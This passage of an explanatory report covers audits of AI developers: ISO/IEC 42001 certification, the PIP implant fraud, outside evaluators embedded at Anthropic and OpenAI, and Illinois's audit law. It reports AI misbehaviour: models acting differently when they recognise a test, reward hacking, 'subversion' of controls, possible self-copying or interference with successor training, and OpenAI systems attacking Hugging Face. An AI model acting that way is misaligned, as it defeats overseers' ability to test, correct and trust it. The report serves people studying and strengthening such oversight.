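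### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from. The organisation may leave out any it considers irrelevant if it explains why.

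The company hires a certification body, which reviews the company's documents and then visits or interviews staff to see whether they follow what the documents say. If the company passes, it gets a three-year certificate, with a shorter audit each year. The auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing models before release, that staff used it for a sample of releases, and that managers discussed the results. The auditor does not have to run the tests or decide whether the results were good enough. A developer could hold a valid certificate while its model gave dangerous answers, provided it had followed its own process for accepting that risk.

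Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also obtained certificates in 2024 or 2025. A certificate covers only what its scope statement names, so a buyer has to read that statement to know whether it covers a particular product. Amazon's first certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and Microsoft's covered its Copilot assistant for office software.

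Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate is evidence only that the company has a process for deciding whether its models have crossed its own danger thresholds and for reviewing those decisions. It would do very little to settle whether the latest models had crossed them.

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It requires audit teams to understand AI technology and its risks, and explains how to calculate the time an audit needs, which limits how far a certifier can undercut its rivals by shortening audits. Under the general rules, a certifier may not advise a client on the system it certifies, and must wait at least two years after giving such advice before certifying that system. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these rules, partly by watching them at work, but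 client companies still choose and pay their certifiers. The certificates described above all predate ISO/IEC 42006, so their holders' later audits will be a better guide to what it achieves.

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so certification to it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. EN 18286 does give that presumption for the quality management system, because it was written around the Act's requirements and the Act's concern with health, safety and fundamental rights.

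### The breast implants behind a valid certificate

Europe has long relied on certificates for quality systems, and the best-known failure of this approach involved a medical device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark but filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in the approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by March 2010, when the French authorities stopped sales.

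PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. It assessed the company's quality management system and its design file, both of which described the approved gel. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Before the auditors came, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone they were using instead. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. French inspectors found the silicone after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

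A French criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. Courts reached different conclusions about the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which said PIP had deceived it too. In Schmitt's case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that it had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

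TÜV Rheinland could thus have done most of what the rules required and still certified a fraud. Like Wirecard's auditor, it relied on evidence that its client controlled. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years, and to test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but has no provision for surprise visits. An AI developer could deceive an auditor as PIP did, with no physical materials to hide, by documenting and testing one version of a model and selling another. A notified body could easily guard against this by testing the product through an ordinary customer's account.

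### Do certified companies perform better?

One scandal cannot show how certificates perform in general. Researchers have studied older ISO standards and similar schemes for years. The better studies compare certified workplaces with comparable uncertified ones over time.

The most relevant evidence concerns workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of the current ISO safety standard. The certified workplaces already had fewer injuries than others before certification, and their injuries and illnesses then fell by about 20% relative to comparable workplaces. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under clean air law. It found that those certified to the environmental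 standard ISO 14001 complied better with the law, after a statistical correction for differences between facilities that seek certification and those that don't.

Results for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, are more mixed on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is designed to make products consistent, so there was no strong reason to expect it to make workplaces safer.

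Certificates were not assigned to these companies at random, so an ambitious new manager might explain both the certificate and the improvement. This matters more to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory than to a customer who only wants to know whether certified suppliers tend to be safer. Compulsory certification would bring in reluctant companies, which may gain little from it. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly improved their environmental performance more than those that did so superficially.

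ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a similar study, and one would be harder to do. Researchers can compare established counts of injuries and emissions across thousands of sites, but AI companies have no common record of failures. The Act's duty to report serious incidents could begin to provide one.

### Box-ticking and comparison

Critics say this approach teaches companies to produce documents. This criticism applies most to ISO/IEC 42001, because a company sets many of its own objectives and the auditor checks whether it pursued them. It also applies to internal control under the AI Act while the only harmonised standard covers management. A company can complete all three checks in Annex VI by comparing documents with each other.

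The paperwork is still useful. Someone at the company has to sign the test reports, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew. If Boeing had been required to put every test in the file, an investigator could have found the alarming simulator result there. Small companies may also run tests they would otherwise have skipped, as some New York employers did when the law first made them examine their data.

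Standards also make companies easier to compare, though at first mainly for officials. A regulator with files from 20 makers of recruitment tools, all arranged under the same headings, can quickly see which maker tested on the fewest people. Applicants will see much less because the technical documentation stays private. The public database will contain each maker's declaration and instructions for use, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. New York requires a cruder figure but prescribes the formula, so readers can compare employers' ratios. Makers in Europe can choose their own accuracy measures until a standard specifies which to use.

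The Commission can extend notified-body assessments to recruitment tools and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. To judge how well internal control has worked, it would need to know how many self-assessed systems fail when someone else tests them, but the Act does not require anyone to collect that figure.

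## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to let outsiders evaluate their models, but they choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices, with access to models and documents that outsiders had rarely seen. The two companies' terms differ considerably, and so far only the evaluators at Anthropic have published findings.

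### What outsiders could do before

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When a developer did share private information, it normally did so under a one-off contract whose terms were rarely public. The developer could influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what was published. Evaluators also often had little time. SecureBio, for example, had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators had no right to a second contract if they displeased the developer.

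Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of frontier developers. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI let in ten months later. They know the work first-hand, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

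Even so, METR's access was growing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all of them. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at product launches.

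### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor can establish without relying on the company.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What it must take on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
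| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Less again, but it cannot rule out serious deception | No |
| 4 | Enough to rule out serious deception | Very little | No |

Suppose a developer states that its monitoring software covers every internal use of a model. An auditor at level 1 might read the statement and check that it fits the other documents. At level 2, the auditor could also question the engineers and look through the monitoring records. But neither check would reveal that someone had run the model on computers that never appeared in those records. An auditor at level 4 would need evidence from a source the company could not edit, much as Wirecard's auditor needed to hear from the bank.

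Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit conclusions should expire. A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but a developer can change a model or the software around it within days of an audit. Each conclusion would therefore list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. An auditor who visits once a year would struggle to notice when that happened.

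### METR reviews a report on sabotage

Anthropic had already let METR review some of its self-assessments in public. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, from October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's models might act on their own against its intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, as did METR (2025), which drew on unredacted internal documents, the company's written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

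METR's review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows more clearly what an outside reader can add. Anthropic again concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It gave METR an unredacted version of the report, dated 11 February 2026, along with other material. METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

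METR's main disagreement concerned the alignment assessment, the tests meant to show whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. METR thought this might have weakened the results and recommended that Anthropic investigate it more deeply. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

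METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A reviewer who judged the tests the same way before launch would have had less reason to endorse the company's conclusion.

Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed that too, described the differences between the two versions in an appendix, and expected the company to update the public report along the same lines. It recommends reading its review of the February version, which shows what it thought of the company's case as first submitted. In May, METR (2026) followed the same procedure for a different risk report, on whether Anthropic's models could automate AI research, and again published reviews of two versions, showing readers the kind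 of revisions they seldom see in a company's own report.

Anthropic kept considerable power over some of these reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of their work or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. A veto does less harm if the company never uses it, but reviewers who want to publish still have to take it into account.

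### The case for working inside

The evaluators' argument for deeper access became more persuasive in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders had usually tested models shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model might already have copied itself somewhere it should not be or interfered with the training of its successor.

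Apollo also points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator cannot learn about these procedures by sending questions to the model. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is sound. It also matches what happened at Boeing, where the important evidence was in simulator results and internal messages long before there was a finished aircraft to inspect.

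In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use company equipment, internal tools and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions.

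Anthropic says it gives evaluators some information it will not publish, either because it could help malicious users or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company says evaluators should be independent and not hold equity in the developer they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

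METR took no money for its first assessment from inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Because METR had no fee to lose, it avoided the most direct pressure on auditors who are paid by the companies they audit.

### OpenAI's terms

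OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and presented it as a way to meet its commitments under a White House accord on AI. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate subject.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for "subversion", or attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also reports that Apollo has worked with OpenAI on related research. That experience should save time, but it also means Apollo may judge methods it helped to examine.

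METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and choose its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring software.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the restrictions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

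Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, although it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks like contract work. He also notes a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but work that a developer uses to improve its own training is closer to consulting than to auditing.

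| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
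| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether important findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Main limit on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Information from staff needs confirmation | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay may be justified, for example while engineers fix a weakness that attackers could exploit. But it also lets a company release a product before customers learn of a problem with it, so the length of the delay matters.

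The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. Transluce will test at least one such model, and Apollo's best argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed on an internal model but worked on a released one, the public would learn only the result for the released one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redaction to it. Transluce could therefore at least report an alarming discovery to people who don't run the company day to day.

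Neither Transluce nor OpenAI's critics think this is the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome a voluntary programme with credible partners while holding Altman to the original promise. That seems fair if the later stages bring more access.

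Transluce's commitment to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused is the most useful term in any of these agreements. Readers who know which records an evaluator was refused can judge how much to discount its conclusions. The commitment does no harm to a company that has no reason to refuse.

### Talking to employees

Documents contain only what the company decided to write down, so an evaluator who wants to know what worried people along the way has to talk to them. OpenAI's rules make that difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", although the company signs it rather than an outside auditor, as in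 accounting. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

The confirmation rule has some justification, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of a project, and a published report based on one conversation could mislead people. The rule on approaches from other staff is harder to defend. An employee with a concern would know that managers would hear about the conversation before it properly started. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list, but this helps only if the assessor already knows whom to ask for.

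OpenAI staff had a recent reason to be cautious. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

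Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed at the time. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do a legitimate job. Other employees also have to decide how to behave without knowing which account is right. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Some of Boeing's representatives had similar fears about reporting pressure, even though Boeing had a formal procedure for doing so.

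A clear written rule that allows staff to answer evaluators' questions and protects those who do would serve both sides better. The company could still list subjects that need special handling, such as security weaknesses. Evaluators could then take silence on other subjects as a sign that staff had nothing to report, which evaluators cannot safely assume now.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

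A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, before and after the public announcement. The team wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development, which no outsider could work out from the finished product. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

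METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had over the previous year and a half. METR combined many benchmarks into a single score and compared how steeply it rose in the two periods. The estimate's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The measure may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3.

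METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the upper end of the confidence interval. Anthropic's criterion was a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, so the evidence is compatible with the company being just below that threshold or well above it.

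In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The same work gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what a developer told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its own research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a more tentative private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called an overall speed-up of more than two "plausible". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"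 would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public wording was not false, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports staying below two. But a reader of the public version would have thought the question more settled than the company did. An outside reader can find this sort of discrepancy in an afternoon, but only with access to the private report.

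METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason for redaction than avoiding embarrassment, especially because the report is about the dangers of moving fast. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

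The redactions matter more than they would in an audit of a bank balance, because other experts might well have read the hidden evidence differently. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. For now, a sceptic has to trust METR's judgement on the central question, although that is easier than trusting Anthropic's.

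This assessment went beyond level 1 on the assurance scale because METR had extensive private data and did not simply accept the company's summary. It fell short of a full level 2 audit because it covered only one kind of risk and left out most of the company's other safety practices.

### Can evaluators stay independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, arguing that METR is too small, that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and that it is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges writes that accountants with comparable personal ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

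Banking offers some evidence that examiners who work close to the firms they supervise can become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, David Beim and Christopher McCurdy's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). Staff told the reviewers that colleagues deferred too readily to the banks. One said the signs of capture had appeared within three weeks of starting the job. The staff were recalling a period when supervision had visibly failed, so they may have remembered the worst of it.

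*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has stronger evidence. Federal and state supervisors in the US take turns examining many of the same banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state supervisors. The researchers linked the states' leniency partly to concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. A supervisor can apparently become lenient by sharing a firm's outlook, without hoping for personal gain, and METR's refusal of payment does not protect it against that.

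Being on site does not guarantee that examiners see what matters either. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people, whereas JPMorgan Chase had about 65 federal examiners on site in 2012. That year, traders in one of the bank's offices lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left that office's results out of its regular reports to the examiners, who failed to notice the omission.

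Unlike METR, bank supervisors can also demand records by law, order a bank to change its conduct and stay when the bank wants them to leave. METR can publish its findings, though, while supervisors usually have to keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are the best evidence so far that it has remained independent. But they came while relations were good, and METR has not yet reported a finding that would force Anthropic to delay an important product.

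Rotating staff would help, since people are less likely to defer to colleagues they have known for only a few months. A second team would also help. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour during training, and if one found a problem in records the other had cleared, outsiders would learn something about both evaluators. Unlike Gujarat's rules, the agreements do not set up a second team as a backcheck, but someone could use it as one.

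Even independent evaluators lack agreed criteria for their audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an evaluator to prove wrong. If the judgement of a few experts has to replace a standard, the public needs to see as much of their evidence as possible, and Anthropic's redactions show how hard that is to arrange. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that access is of limited use without expertise and repeatable tests.

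These agreements do not require either company to stop a training run or postpone a release after a bad report. An evaluator can publish its concerns and, at OpenAI, take some of them to the board's safety committee. In November, NPR reported that METR's findings had prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI. Apollo and Transluce will not finish their work at OpenAI until 2027.

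## Illinois, California and the White House accord: new audit duties for frontier developers

METR could inspect Anthropic's records in 2026 only because Anthropic allowed it, since no US law then required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require them to from January 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to each hire one by 31 December 2026. The Illinois law builds on earlier laws in California and New York, under which developers publish their own safety policies and do most of the checking themselves.

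### California and New York: write a framework and keep to it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results would cause concern and how it would respond. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

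Under California's SB 53, a company has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

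New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, follows the same template. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Its duties start in January 2027.

These laws make developers' voluntary safety promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a developer could publish a safety policy, ignore it and face little more than criticism. But officials still have to find out that a company has broken its framework. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, the attorney general will probably hear about it only from an employee.

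California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside audit every year. A draft of SB 53 also included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote.

### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's definitions and thresholds closely match those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both sources are law firms' briefings for clients who may have to comply.

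Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. The count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below 10²⁶ by splitting the training into stages. But a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition however capable it is. As developers learn to train more efficiently, some powerful models may not be subject to the audit.

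The Act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not qualify, nor would a biased hiring tool.

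### Choosing the auditor

A company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could apparently meet that condition by subcontracting the technical work.

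These rules are closer to New York City's than to the EU's. Illinois does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same client or expressly stop it from selling the client other services. The Act also does not define "financial interest". A developer could argue that a firm that had been paid to help write its framework was still free to audit it. The Act also leaves unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from Anthropic, would count as an interest.

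The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, the first phrase means a specific set of rules. AI safety has no equivalent, so each auditor will have to decide which methods qualify.

### What the auditor sees and reports

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. An auditor could therefore compare public and private accounts of the same risk, as METR did with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or using the models directly, and a reluctant company might argue that neither counts as "materials".

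The company can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note taking and copying. It has good reason to, since a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But inspectors of US accounting firms judge an audit by reading the auditor's file, and an AI auditor who was not allowed to keep notes would leave very little to inspect.

The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company "substantially complied". The report explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Finally, it describes the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

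Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report can also get a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

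The bill text that the Illinois General Assembly considered before enactment lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers' violations include failing to have an audit, misleading the public about catastrophic risk and breaking their own frameworks. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty itself, but the attorney general could use the auditor's list of deviations to bring a case.

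### Two gaps in the audit's reach

The Act requires an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks and public disclosures, but the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a separate section. An auditor would check whether the framework explains how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the Act does not clearly require a check on whether the company reported every incident. Cruise's omission from its crash reports shows why such a check would be useful.

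The second gap is that the pre-enactment text does not expressly protect safety staff who take a concern to the outside auditor. It protects them when they go to state or federal officials, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. It also requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it. After the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees elsewhere may hesitate to approach an auditor without express protection.

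### Auditing a weak framework

An auditor in Illinois judges a company mostly against the company's own promises. Two imaginary developers show what follows.

Developer A states in its framework that it tests every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a safety committee decides whether the results are acceptable. Developer B promises to ask each model 500 questions, have three outside biologists rate the answers, and hold back any model that gives dangerous help on more than 40% of the questions until the company has added safeguards.

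Each company then builds a model that gives dangerous help on 60% of the questions. Developer A's committee meets, decides that the result is acceptable and releases the model. Developer B spends five weeks adding safeguards before release, but one of the three biologists drops out and the company doesn't find a replacement.

| Question for the auditor | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Did it run the promised tests? | Yes | Yes, but with two biologists instead of three |
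| Did it follow its own rule on release? | Yes, the committee decided | Yes, it delayed the release |
| Likely conclusion | Substantially complied | Substantially complied, with a deviation |
| Was the model safe to release? | Outside the audit | Outside the audit |

Developer B took more care and received the worse report. It could also face a penalty for breaking its framework, while developer A has broken nothing. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, which gives some protection against weakening a framework later but not against one that was weak from the start.

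Developer A's auditor could still confirm that the company tested the version it released, that the committee saw the 60% result before deciding, and that the public summary reported the result fairly. Outsiders could then argue about whether 60% was acceptable. But the auditor could not conclude that the committee had decided correctly, or that the test would have detected every serious danger. A customer also could not infer that the two companies' models were equally safe because both companies had passed.

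A strict auditor might go further. The Act requires a framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, and a bare reference to a committee arguably describes no threshold, though a more lenient auditor could accept it. The Act doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the outcome may depend largely on how the first few auditors interpret that phrase. Auditors can also say that a framework is weak, even if the company has complied with it.

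The audit covers the Act's ban on misleading statements, which gives the auditor another way to criticise a company whose framework promises very little. If developer A told the public that its model posed no meaningful biological risk, the auditor would have to compare that claim with the 60% result. The company could defend a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances.

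Even a simple factual check can miss a breach if it covers only a sample of decisions. Suppose a developer makes 20 decisions covered by its framework in a year, and skips a required step in two of them. An auditor who examines five decisions at random has a 55% chance of seeing neither breach. With ten decisions, the chance is still 24%. Accountants have to work from samples because a large company has millions of transactions. AI developers make far fewer major release decisions, so their auditors could reasonably check all of them.

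### Who would check the auditors?

Illinois does not put anyone in charge of approving or inspecting auditors. Two bills in California would address that problem.

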